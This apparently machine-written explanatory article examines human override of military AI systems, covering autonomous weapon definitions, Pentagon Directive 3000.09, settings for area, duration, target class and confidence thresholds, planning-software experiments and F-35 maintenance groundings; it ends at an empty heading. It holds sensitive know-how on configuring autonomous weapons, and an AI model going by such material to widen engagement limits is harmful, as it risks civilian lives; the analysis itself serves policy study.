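# Human override of military AI systems: operating limits, lost flexibility and the consequences of overriding

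## What an override is and what it acts on

A person overrides a military AI system by replacing what it would do, or would not do, with their own decision. Armed forces use AI to pick out targets in sensor data, to recommend how to strike them and, in some weapons, to fire without human approval. All of these systems have limits, meaning anything in the system or its terms of use that rules out actions a commander might want. For example, a gun may fire only within a certain sector, a planning tool may offer only some routes, or a company's contract may forbid certain uses of its model. The operator is the person at the controls, while the commander has authority over the operation and answers for how the system is used. Either might override the system because they think that it, or one of its limits, is wrong in a particular case.

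### From sensor to strike

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the path from detection to attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If the target is a rocket launcher mounted on a truck, a drone's camera might first pick up a vehicle (find). Analysts turn more sensors on it until they know what it is and exactly where it is (fix), and the sensors then follow it as it moves (track). Staff choose a weapon, check the strike and obtain approval (target). They check it against the no-strike list, the likely harm to civilians and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when, where and against whom it may use force. This step can take the longest because it involves so many checks. The weapon's operator then receives the order and fires (engage), and sensors observe the result (assess). If the target is fleeting,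 staff may have only minutes to complete the whole chain, so they do several steps at once.

Software can do part of this work or nearly all of it, and its share is growing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in choosing targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on internal documents seen by Bloomberg.

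A person can have one of three roles in the use of a weapon system. They can approve each attack before it happens, supervise a system that fires on its own and stop it if necessary, or set limits beforehand, such as the area, hours and kinds of target, and then leave the system to operate alone. Policy writers call these roles in, on and out of the loop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the Pentagon's categories of weapon. U.S. policy does not prohibit weapons that work with the human out of the loop, contrary to a number of news reports. It requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, which covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon and need not involve manual control. Allies word the requirement differently. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain asks for appropriate human oversight,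 and NATO asks for judgment and care with clear human responsibility.

Whether a person is in the loop or on it can depend on which tasks count as part of the process. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. A driver who steers and switches the device on is in the loop if the process includes those tasks, but on the loop if it includes only the management of speed and distance. The same difficulty arises with the drone wingmen that the U.S. Air Force is developing. A pilot in a crewed aircraft is meant to "call plays" that the drones carry out, and it is unclear whether that pilot is in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who gives only an initial order as out of the loop.

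DiNapoli, a U.S. Army lawyer, would stop using the term "loop" altogether, partly because it draws attention away from decisions people made earlier, in design and planning. For overrides, it is probably enough to specify which step a person can override. Saying that a pilot is "on the loop" leaves unclear whether the pilot can cancel a drone's next shot or only its mission.

### Weapons that fire and software that advises

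An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition is close to the one in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on the subject. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them, arguably met it in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Newer weapons are harder to classify. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security treats it as a working example. But *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has fielded a drone that handles everything from route to strike by itself, though Russia has come closest.

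A supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can watch and stop. The standard example is the Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since 1980. It automatically searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). The crew can order it to hold fire, but they have little time. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire. If a sailor takes two seconds to react, the gun fires 150 rounds in that time.

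A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions, and leaves the action to people. An American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which shows commanders information on a digital map. The U.S. military uses it in all its combatant commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and in March 2026 the Pentagon moved to give it permanent funding.

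CSIS argues that the distinction between advisory software and weapons will not last. Under the Pentagon's test, a system is an autonomous weapon if it selects and engages targets, whether or not it flies. Software that assigns targets to drones and determines when they strike would pass that test, so CSIS wants the definition to cover it. This is a sound reading of the test, but it applies more to future software than to the current Maven, which CSIS itself describes as an intelligence and targeting tool that does not yet run thousands of drones at once.

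Which kind of system a force has depends on its orders as well as its engineering. The Altius drone, from the American firm Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as a supervised weapon. Yet according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A new order could change the drone's category without any new parts.

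An override takes a different form on each kind of system. With Phalanx, it means halting an action that has begun or is about to begin. On weapons that allow it, an override can also mean forcing an action, such as firing at an aircraft the system has classed as harmless. If nobody can reach a weapon after launch, a person can override it only beforehand, by calling off the launch or changing the search area. Maven gives advice and takes no action that could be halted, so an officer overrides it by declining a recommended target or striking something the software never proposed.

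Rejecting advice may be the easiest of these to neglect in practice, even though the machine cannot act unless a person does. People tend to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it (automation bias), and an officer who approves every recommendation has little more than formal control. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

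### Stopping and permitting

There are two kinds of override. A stopping override prevents or ends an action that the system would have taken. A permitting override makes the system do something that its limits forbid. The roboticist Ronald Arkin included both in a design for an armed robot. Whether either kind is right depends on whether the system assessed the situation correctly.

| | The system or its limit was wrong | The system or its limit was right |
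|---|---|---|
| Stopping override | Prevents a mistaken attack | Loses a sound attack, or leaves a threat to get through |
| Permitting override | Recovers a useful action | Causes the harm that the limit was there to prevent |

The bad outcomes in the right-hand column differ in severity. If an operator wrongly stops a strike on a parked rocket launcher, the launcher is still there and the commander can often try again. A commander who wrongly permits a strike on a building cannot undo it, and has overridden a limit that somebody set because they foresaw trouble in such cases. This difference is the argument for making it easy to stop a system and hard to push it past its limits.

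Defensive weapons are a serious exception, because stopping one can be a deadlier mistake than letting it fire. Phalanx, for example, is the inner layer of a ship's defence, used against missiles that have got past everything else. A sailor who wrongly holds its fire may have no time to correct the mistake before the missile hits.

The time pressure also differs. A stopping override has to take effect before the machine finishes an action it has already begun. The machine does not act before a permitting override, so there is time for a second opinion as long as the target stays put.

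### Where limits come from

Many limits come from commanders, who fix the area, the hours and the kinds of target before an operation starts. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, reads the Pentagon's directive as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Commanders can usually lift a limit themselves unless it came from a higher headquarters.

Planning and maintenance software also contains limits, often ones that nobody thought of as limits. A route planner leaves out roads that its map marks as impassable. A maintenance program lists an aircraft as unfit to fly, and the aircraft is then left out of every plan based on that list. These limits are hard to override because a commander can reject a bad recommendation but is unlikely to notice that the software left out an option.

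Supplier limits come from the company that provides the AI, which can write them into a contract, train its model to decline certain requests, or add technical controls that block those requests. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. An officer in the field cannot lift such a limit by giving an order. If the model declines, the officer has to do the task another way or wait for someone to settle the matter with the company.

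### Counting what a limit costs

Limits reduce flexibility, which here means how many useful courses of action remain open and how quickly a force can switch between them. Both can be measured. Suppose a commander has a group of attack drones and could use them to stop an enemy column at any of five places on the roads through and around a town. Flying between any two of these places takes ten minutes, straight over the rooftops. Then a limit closes the town's airspace to the drones. They can no longer use the two places inside the town, and flying between the other three now takes twenty minutes because they must go around the outskirts. If the column is forty minutes away, the commander now has three courses of action instead of five, and time to change the plan twice instead of four times.

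The count includes only useful courses of action. If both places in the town lay beside a crowded hospital, a strike there was probably never a real option, and the only loss from the limit is flying time. The count also treats all courses as equal, so whether the best one is still available is a separate question.

A permitting override restores some of the lost flexibility, but getting permission takes time. If permission to cross the town takes five minutes, all five places are open again and a switch takes fifteen minutes. If permission takes fifteen minutes, a switch takes twenty-five, and the drones would do better to go around the town unless the commander needs one of the two places in it.

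An air force may have hundreds of targets within reach and still be slow to switch between them, so it helps to keep the number of options and the time to switch as separate figures. The U.S. Air Force normally spends 72 to 96 hours preparing each day's order for air operations, and usually has five such orders at different stages at any time. For targets that turn up later, planners can keep aircraft on call or divert some from other missions. That cuts the delay to minutes, though the diverted aircraft may be carrying the wrong bombs for the new target.

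Limits prevent some errors but also block some good actions. A permitting override recovers good actions but lets some errors back in. A stopping override works more like an extra limit, applied late and to a single case. Commanders therefore face a trade-off, because no combination of limits and overrides eliminates both errors and blocked good actions. The U.S. Department of Defense accepts this in its directive, under which minimising failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Air Force doctrine has commanders weigh the danger to civilians and to their own side against the risk of not attacking in time.

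An override improves on a looser limit only if the person using it can tell sound strikes from mistaken ones better than the limit does, perhaps because that person can see something the limit's author could not. Suppose, for illustration, that a limit blocks a hundred strikes over a campaign, of which ninety would have been sound and ten mistaken. If commanders override it thirty times, choosing no better than chance, they can expect to get back twenty-seven sound strikes and cause three mistaken ones. They could have had the same result by loosening the limit, without having to decide case by case.

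## Setting limits on area, time and targets

Before an autonomous weapon is used, someone has to decide where, for how long and what kinds of target it may attack. They also have to decide what level of confidence its software must reach, how many attacks it may make, and what it does if it loses contact with its operator. The designers fix some of these settings in advance, higher headquarters may fix others, and the commander chooses the rest. Each setting can be tight or loose, and the drawbacks differ considerably from one setting to the next.

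### Area and duration

A tight area keeps the weapon away from people and vehicles that the commander's staff have not checked, but targets can leave it. If a drone has to break off at the edge of the area, a truck that crosses the edge is safe, and an enemy who works out where the edge is can park just beyond it.

A larger search area lets the drone follow the truck, but it also takes in more of everything else. The amount rises quickly because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. If there is one civilian truck that looks like the target in every two square kilometres, a search circle with a radius of two kilometres contains about six of them, and one with a radius of four kilometres contains about twenty-five.

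A weapon with a short time limit may reach it before the target appears, and the force then has to launch another. A longer limit allows more time to search, but the commander's information goes out of date in the meantime. A road that was empty at six in the morning may have a market on it by eight. The landmine is the extreme case, because it covers only a few square metres but often has no time limit and can kill a farmer years after the war.

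Limits on area and duration have to be set together because targets move. A tank column averaging 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in the 20 minutes after a drone spots it, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. The commander can accept that search area, use a faster weapon, or get a fresh sighting just before the attack. A fresh sighting is probably best because it allows a small area and a short duration, but it requires a sensor over the column and a working link.

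### Kinds of target and number of attacks

A target class can be as narrow as one type of radar signal, but the enemy can then protect the radar by switching it off, and the weapon will not attack the missile launcher parked beside it. A broader class such as "armoured vehicle" includes the launcher's escort, but also armoured ambulances and captured vehicles that the commander's own side is now using. Even a narrow class cannot prevent some mistakes, because a tank whose crew has surrendered is the same model as one whose crew is still fighting.

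The choice of target class can also change which rules apply. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. So a drone that an operator sends against one formation is semi-autonomous, while the same drone ordered to attack any tank of that model is an autonomous weapon and normally needs approval from senior officials.

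A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a repeated mistake. If the software mistakes a certain farm machine for a rocket launcher, it will probably do so every time, and so will every drone in a swarm that runs the same software. With a cap of three attacks, the worst outcome is three wrecked machines and the deaths of anyone in them. But the cap also prevents the system from attacking real targets once it has reached the limit. A ship's gun with a cap of three could not stop a fourth missile, so a low cap makes little sense for close defence. In an attack on a populated area, the cap can make the drones wait after the third attack until an operator has looked at the results. If the drones destroy themselves on impact, the commander can set the same cap by launching only three.

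### Lost contact

A weapon that loses its communications link might continue the whole mission, finish only an attack that an operator has already approved, circle and wait, fly home or destroy itself. Anyone with a jammer can defeat a weapon that always abandons its mission when the link fails, but if the weapon always continues, nobody can supervise it or call it off at a time when something may already have gone wrong.

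A common compromise is to let a weapon that loses contact with its operator finish only the attack already approved. Just Security gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone whose earlier versions could keep pursuing a target chosen by an operator even when the data link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could correct their flight paths after losing the signal. The Turkish Kargu-2 is a disputed case. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection, and some analysts concluded that it had operated as a fully autonomous weapon. The manufacturer, STM, rejects that description.

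Forces have a strong reason to let a weapon continue its mission after it loses contact. The Congressional Research Service gives operations with poor or no communications as the main use for lethal autonomous weapons, and a weapon that aborts when it loses contact is of little use under heavy jamming. A commander who expects jamming should therefore plan as if nobody will be able to stop the weapon after launch, and limit the area, duration and target class to what would be acceptable without supervision.

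### The confidence threshold

Recognition software typically gives each object a score for how likely it is to be a target. The confidence threshold is the score an object must reach before the weapon may fire at it. This setting determines how the weapon treats doubtful cases that the limits on area, time and type of target have not already ruled out.

In this example, an air-defence system is following 100 tracks (objects its sensors have detected in the air), five of which are hostile. The figures below are invented, and the last two rows assume that the system's errors are independent.

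| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hostile tracks engaged | 98% | 90% |
| Share of other tracks wrongly engaged | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected number of hostile tracks missed | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected number of wrongful engagements | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Chance of missing at least one hostile track | 10% | 41% |
| Chance of at least one wrongful engagement | 85% | 17% |

Because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones nineteen to one, even a 2% error rate means that many of the tracks fired at are harmless. With the loose threshold, the system fires at 6.8 tracks on average, and 28% of them are harmless. With the strict threshold, it fires at 4.7, and 4% are harmless.

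Loosening the threshold prevents 0.4 misses and causes 1.71 more wrongful engagements, so it is worth doing only if a miss is at least 4.3 times as bad as a wrongful engagement (1.71 divided by 0.4). How much worse a miss is depends on what the attackers can do and who else is in the air. The next table gives the expected deaths in four situations, from both hostile tracks that get through and wrongful engagements.

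| Each hostile track that gets through kills | The other tracks are | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people | drones with nobody aboard | 3 | 15 |
| 30 people | friendly jets with a crew of two | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| 1 person | friendly jets with a crew of two | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 30 people | airliners with 150 people aboard | 288 | 43.5 |

The loose threshold is better against heavy missiles when the other air traffic is mostly drones or military jets. It is worse against small drones that kill one person each, and far worse among airliners. A count of deaths leaves out much, including the legal difference between a ship's crew and airline passengers, but accounting for that difference would strengthen the case for the strict threshold near airliners.

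Even the strict threshold is unacceptable in the last row, because 28.5 of the 43.5 deaths come from shooting down airliners. A commander in that situation needs a different limit, such as a ban on firing into civil air corridors or a requirement that an operator approve every shot.

The best threshold also depends on the number of attackers. If 50 of the 100 tracks are hostile, loosening the threshold prevents four misses and causes 0.9 more wrongful engagements. The loose setting is then better unless a wrongful engagement is more than 4.4 times as bad as a miss. A threshold that suits a mass attack can therefore be wrong an hour later, when most tracks are harmless again.

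A commander can also use both thresholds. The system then fires by itself at tracks that pass the strict one, and an operator judges those that pass only the loose one. In the example, about two tracks in every hundred go to the operator, and roughly one in five of those is hostile. This is a light workload, provided the operator has time to judge them.

Real error rates are less stable than these. They are measured in tests, and an enemy who learns how the software tells a missile from an airliner will try to make missiles fly like airliners.

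### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and within other relevant limits on its use. It gives no figures for any of these limits. If the weapon cannot meet them, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. Senior officials must confirm that the design meets this requirement before formal development begins.

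The directive requires limits that match the commander's intention, but it does not specify how tight they should be. A commander who wanted a drone to search a whole valley for a day could satisfy this clause, though the requirement for appropriate human judgment and the law of war would still apply. A weapon that has lost its link cannot get further input, so under the clause it has to stop once it can no longer finish within its limits.

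Testing has to give enough confidence that a weapon will stay within its limits in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The Department of Defense wants to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but again gives no number.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The main exception is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles and drones by firing at objects such as missiles, not at people. This exception makes sense because failing to stop a missile may be worse than firing by mistake. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need. A recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

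Officials approve a weapon for particular uses, and commanders must use it in line with its design, testing and approval. A modified version needs a new review if its targets, surroundings or algorithms differ substantially from those the officials approved. In practice, a commander can tighten the settings freely but can loosen them only within the approved limits.

### The update due in September 2026

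The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. Searches in early December found no published update. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, but the 2023 version was cleared for public release and a replacement probably would be too. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but it does not have to tell the public.

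The Pentagon has continued to issue other guidance. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for a new command to run the military's drone efforts. The article does not mention the 2023 directive, which still applies unless the Pentagon has replaced it without publicity.

The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what an update would change. In it, the White House asks for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and demands that no supplier be able to disable them. It uses "controllability" to mean the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to take corrective action as needed. This definition doesn't specify whether the correction has to come in time to stop an attack or could come after it, in the settings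 for the next one.

Congress may add requirements. Arms Control Today reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Under the draft, weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. A strict reading might rule out weapons meant to work beyond radio contact, but the committee also broadly endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work as expected against an adaptive enemy. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

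### Whether control lies mainly in the settings

Arguably, people control an autonomous weapon mainly through its settings, and live supervision adds little. U.S. policy is compatible with this view, since the human judgment it requires can come before launch. Critics at the hearing that Oliverio covered feared that attacks would happen too fast for anyone to check them. If they are right, whoever chose the settings has already determined most of the result.

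To test this with the threshold example, suppose the commander has chosen the loose threshold where airliners are flying, and an operator watching the system can stop any shot. If the operator catches half of the wrongful engagements, 0.95 remain, five times as many as the strict threshold would have produced without an operator. To match the strict threshold, the operator would have to stop 90% of the wrongful engagements and no more than about 8% of the sound ones.

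That is a high standard for someone with seconds to decide and the same radar picture as the machine, and automation bias makes it harder to meet. It is more reasonable for an operator with several minutes, a line to civil air traffic control and information that the software lacks. Live oversight can therefore make up for bad settings when attacks are few and slow and the operator has separate information, but when attacks are fast and numerous, the outcome depends mostly on the settings.

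A stopping override also cannot correct settings that are too tight. If the strict threshold keeps the system from engaging a missile, there is no shot to stop. The operator would have to notice that the system has not engaged the missile and make it fire, which is possible only if the system is designed to allow a permitting override.

The main reply to the argument is that no setting covers every situation. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is unclear whether the swarm is now allowed to hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. If the settings forbid this, the drones may return without attacking a target that everyone agrees is legitimate. If the settings allow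 it, the drones may attack tanks from another unit, or follow one into a village that nobody had checked because the formation was in open country.

A defender of prior settings can answer that the directive already covers this case, because a weapon that can no longer do what the commander intended should stop or refer the matter to an operator. The commander can also set in advance what the weapon does in an unexpected situation. This is a good answer for scattered tanks, because software can detect that a formation has broken up.

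Requiring the weapon to request operator input when conditions change does not help if the weapon cannot detect the change. Suppose a commander lists a barracks as a target and, after the last reconnaissance flight, families move in to shelter. The building is in the right place and has the right shape, the time limit has not expired, and the software's confidence is high, so the weapon would not request input. An operator watching the video might see children in the yard and cancel the attack. The directive's definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which is a reason to keep a working means of stopping the weapon however carefully the commander has chosen the settings.

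Settings also go out of date. A weapon whose threshold leads it to wrongly engage 0.2% of harmless tracks in tests may have a much higher error rate after the enemy changes tactics or the weapon moves to another region. The directive requires monitoring for such changes, but how well this works in practice is uncertain. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who were each involved in building a military AI project. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. These ten projects are a small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. If nobody monitors a weapon in service, its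 commander will keep choosing thresholds based on test results that may no longer hold.

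## Planning and maintenance software that narrows the options

Planning and maintenance programs can limit an operation even though they don't fire weapons. A planning program may show a short list of plans, ranked by goals set earlier, and busy staff may not consider others. It can also tie many units into one schedule, so that moving one aircraft disrupts the others and late changes become difficult. A maintenance program may ground aircraft that are fit to fly.

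### What goes into a plan and what stays out

Mary Cummings and other researchers at MIT ran experiments, published from 2010 on, with a test system called OPS-USERS. In it, one operator supervises four unmanned vehicles: two surveillance drones, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search an area for tanks and boats, follow what they find, and attack hostile targets if the operator approves. The software is much simpler than today's tools, so it is easier to see how a planner produces a plan.

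The planner starts with a list of tasks and their priorities, the state of each vehicle and a rule for scoring plans. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes the original rule, which rewarded plans that assigned many high-priority tasks and kept switching times short. A later version let operators turn five goals on or off: covering the area, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Each goal had a weight of 1 when on and 0.05 when off, except destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when off.

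Suppose, as a simplification, that the planner scores each plan by adding up its weighted goals, with a weight of 1 for a goal that is on and 0.05 for one that is off. A wide plan covers 80% of the area and tracks 20% of the known targets, while a close plan covers 30% and tracks all of them. With only area coverage on, the wide plan scores 0.81 and the close plan 0.35. With only tracking on, the wide plan scores 0.24 and the close plan 1.02. An operator who sees only the higher-scoring plan may never learn that the other exists.

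Anything missing from the score has no effect on the ranking. If the scoring rule leaves out hospitals, a route over a hospital scores the same as an equally long route around it. In August 2025 the U.S. Air Force tested AI planning tools in an experiment called DASH 2, and some of their plans had faults of this kind. A general involved told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as not accounting for which sensor suits the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). An officer has to know about sensors and weather to spot that mistake, because the plan otherwise looks complete.

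Late changes are difficult because the parts of a plan depend on each other. In OPS-USERS, the vehicles divide up tasks by auction: each vehicle bids the amount by which a task would improve its own plan's score, and the highest bidder gets the task. The operator cannot send a particular vehicle anywhere. To change the plan, the operator has to add a task. The vehicles then reallocate the work, so a request for one search can move several of them.

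For example, suppose drone A is watching a bridge, drone B a wood and drone C a convoy, in that order of priority. The commander now wants to look at a village, which A can reach in five minutes. B is 15 minutes from the bridge, and C is 20 minutes from the wood and 40 from the bridge. If A leaves, the quickest way to cover the two more important places is to move B to the bridge and C to the wood. The bridge is then unwatched for 15 minutes and the wood for 20, and no drone is left to watch the convoy. Sending C to the village instead might take 25 minutes, but the bridge and the wood would stay covered. Before launch, the commander could have made this change by editing a list.

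Crewed aircraft have the same problem on a larger scale. Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that a bomber may have several ways to approach a target, each requiring its own refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. If the commander changes the route an hour before take-off, the tanker may be in the wrong place.

Faster software may make late changes easier. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) demonstrated a program that works out alternatives during a ground battle, quickly enough for some decisions. The study did not settle whether the program could replan faster by starting from partial results, or how commanders should work with it.

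### Accepting, changing and rejecting automated plans

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) had OPS-USERS prompt operators to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could accept the plan, reject it or try to modify it. Frequent prompts increased their workload and reduced performance. But operators who ignored the prompts also did worse, and worked harder, than those who cooperated with the planner. This suggests that more overriding is not always better. However, operators chose whether to cooperate, and those with video game experience cooperated more, so skill may explain part of the difference.

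In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 operators a dial to set the interval themselves, from one second to six minutes. Operators used the dial in 54 of 87 trials, but the starting value, which somebody else had chosen, still had a strong influence. The median setting over a trial was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and 93 when it started at 120. Operators also found the fewest targets in the trials that started at 30 seconds.

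The experiment with adjustable goals had 30 participants, nearly all without military service, in three groups of ten. One group could not change the planner's goals, one could select a single goal at a time, and one could select any combination. Each participant ran two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the rules of engagement changed every five minutes. Clare and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in overall mission performance. The operators who could combine goals understood the situation better and were more confident than those with fixed goals. But one of the operators who could combine goals still complained about the planner: "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

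Operators limited to one goal at a time changed the setting an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for those who could combine goals. Three of them destroyed a target when the rules forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Three people are too few to prove much, but partial control over a planner may be worse than either full control or none.

In one mission, the rules forbade all strikes for the first ten minutes, but the planner kept proposing them and the operators in the group with fixed goals could not turn that goal off. All ten had to cancel at least one strike. The cancel button also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown, and many operators did not change it back when the rules later allowed strikes. As a result, their overrides also removed legitimate targets from later plans.

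More recent experiments use current AI, but with civilians. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people worked with AI assistants that drew up a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out. Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 edited at least one. Taking part in the planning also increased people's frustration, mental load and sense of time pressure. People will evidently change a machine's plan if the software lets them, but military staff under fire may not have the time or attention to do so.

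The best evidence that a list narrows choices comes from medicine. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared clinicians who saw an AI's list of treatment options with clinicians who decided unaided. Half of the lists were deliberately poor.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a listed plan, all cases | 15.6% | 38.5% |
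| Chose a listed plan, good list | 29.7% | 57.2% |
| Chose a listed plan, poor list | 1.8% | 17.8% |
| Chose a good plan that the AI advised them to avoid | 15.5% | 4.1% |

A poor list made clinicians about ten times as likely to choose plans that almost nobody would have chosen unaided. Yet more than 60% of clinicians given a list chose something not on it. The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to planning software, because a program that marks a good option as bad has much the same effect as one that leaves it out.

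### The Army War College games

Less evidence comes from military staffs. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025. In one, a team on a staff course used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a war game set in the Pacific. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, but the players turned to it as soon as they were allowed to. Donovan's first plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, but one still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to adjust and nearly lost.

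In the other exercise, Army strategists in training drafted a U.S. response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, none of the students considered it, and Donovan did not bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf see this as the AI failing to prompt new thinking, but the students had missed Taiwan on their own. Their final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they were able to depart from it.

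Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they do not compare these teams with others that planned unaided. Two exercises cannot show that heavy automation leads commanders to follow pre-programmed plans, especially when one of them partly contradicts this. The Pacific game does show how it could happen, because the team received the machine's plan before thinking about the problem and used it as the starting point for everything else. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore want planners to work on a problem themselves before they consult the AI.

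### Aircraft wrongly shown as unfit to fly

The best-documented military case is in the maintenance of the F-35 fighter, which depends on a logistics system called ALIS to track parts, repairs and inspections. Many parts have an electronic record that shows, among other things, how long they can stay in use. F-35 policy requires all these records to be in ALIS before the aircraft can fly. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the same complaint from all five bases that GAO auditors visited. Records were often wrong, corrupt or missing, and ALIS then signalled that an aircraft should stay on the ground when maintainers knew that its parts were sound.

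One base had between zero and 400 problems with records each week over six months in 2019. Another base received 263 spare parts in June 2018, and 213 of them came without the required record. If staff could not fix a record themselves, they had to send a request to the contractor and wait, sometimes for months. One base lost 9,262 hours in a year this way, or 9% of the time its aircraft could have flown.

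Wrong groundings can also reduce the number of possible missions by a larger share than the number of available aircraft. Suppose a squadron has 12 aircraft and sends them out in fours. Two have real faults, and the software wrongly grounds three more. The ten sound aircraft could fly two missions at once, but a planner working from the software's list of seven will offer only one.

Squadron leaders could make a permitting override by accepting the risk and flying the aircraft anyway. At the base with up to 400 problems a week, aircraft commonly flew with more than 20 bad or missing records. Leaders' willingness to do this varied by base and type of part. One commander normally required maintainers to fix the data first, but told GAO that in wartime the squadron would fly without the corrections. Overrides would then become routine when maintainers had the least time to check them.

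Users also saw a danger in this habit, because a squadron that keeps ignoring false alerts may ignore a real one. If one alert in 400 is genuine, someone who dismisses all 400 will be right 399 times but will send up one faulty aircraft.

Units at all five bases also kept their own records outside ALIS, some in spreadsheets. One base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three to five full-time staff. Maintainers trusted these records more than ALIS data, but users warned that someone tracking information by hand could overlook a critical detail.

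The Pentagon said in 2020 that it would replace ALIS with a new logistics system. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2020), testimony given to Congress that July, described the plan and warned of key uncertainties in the redesign. The share of time that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions has since fallen, from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). That share also falls when aircraft really are broken, so the drop does not show that the new software failed. To find out what the replacement changed, the Pentagon would have to compare how many sound aircraft bad data grounded before and after it.

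### The case that software widens the options

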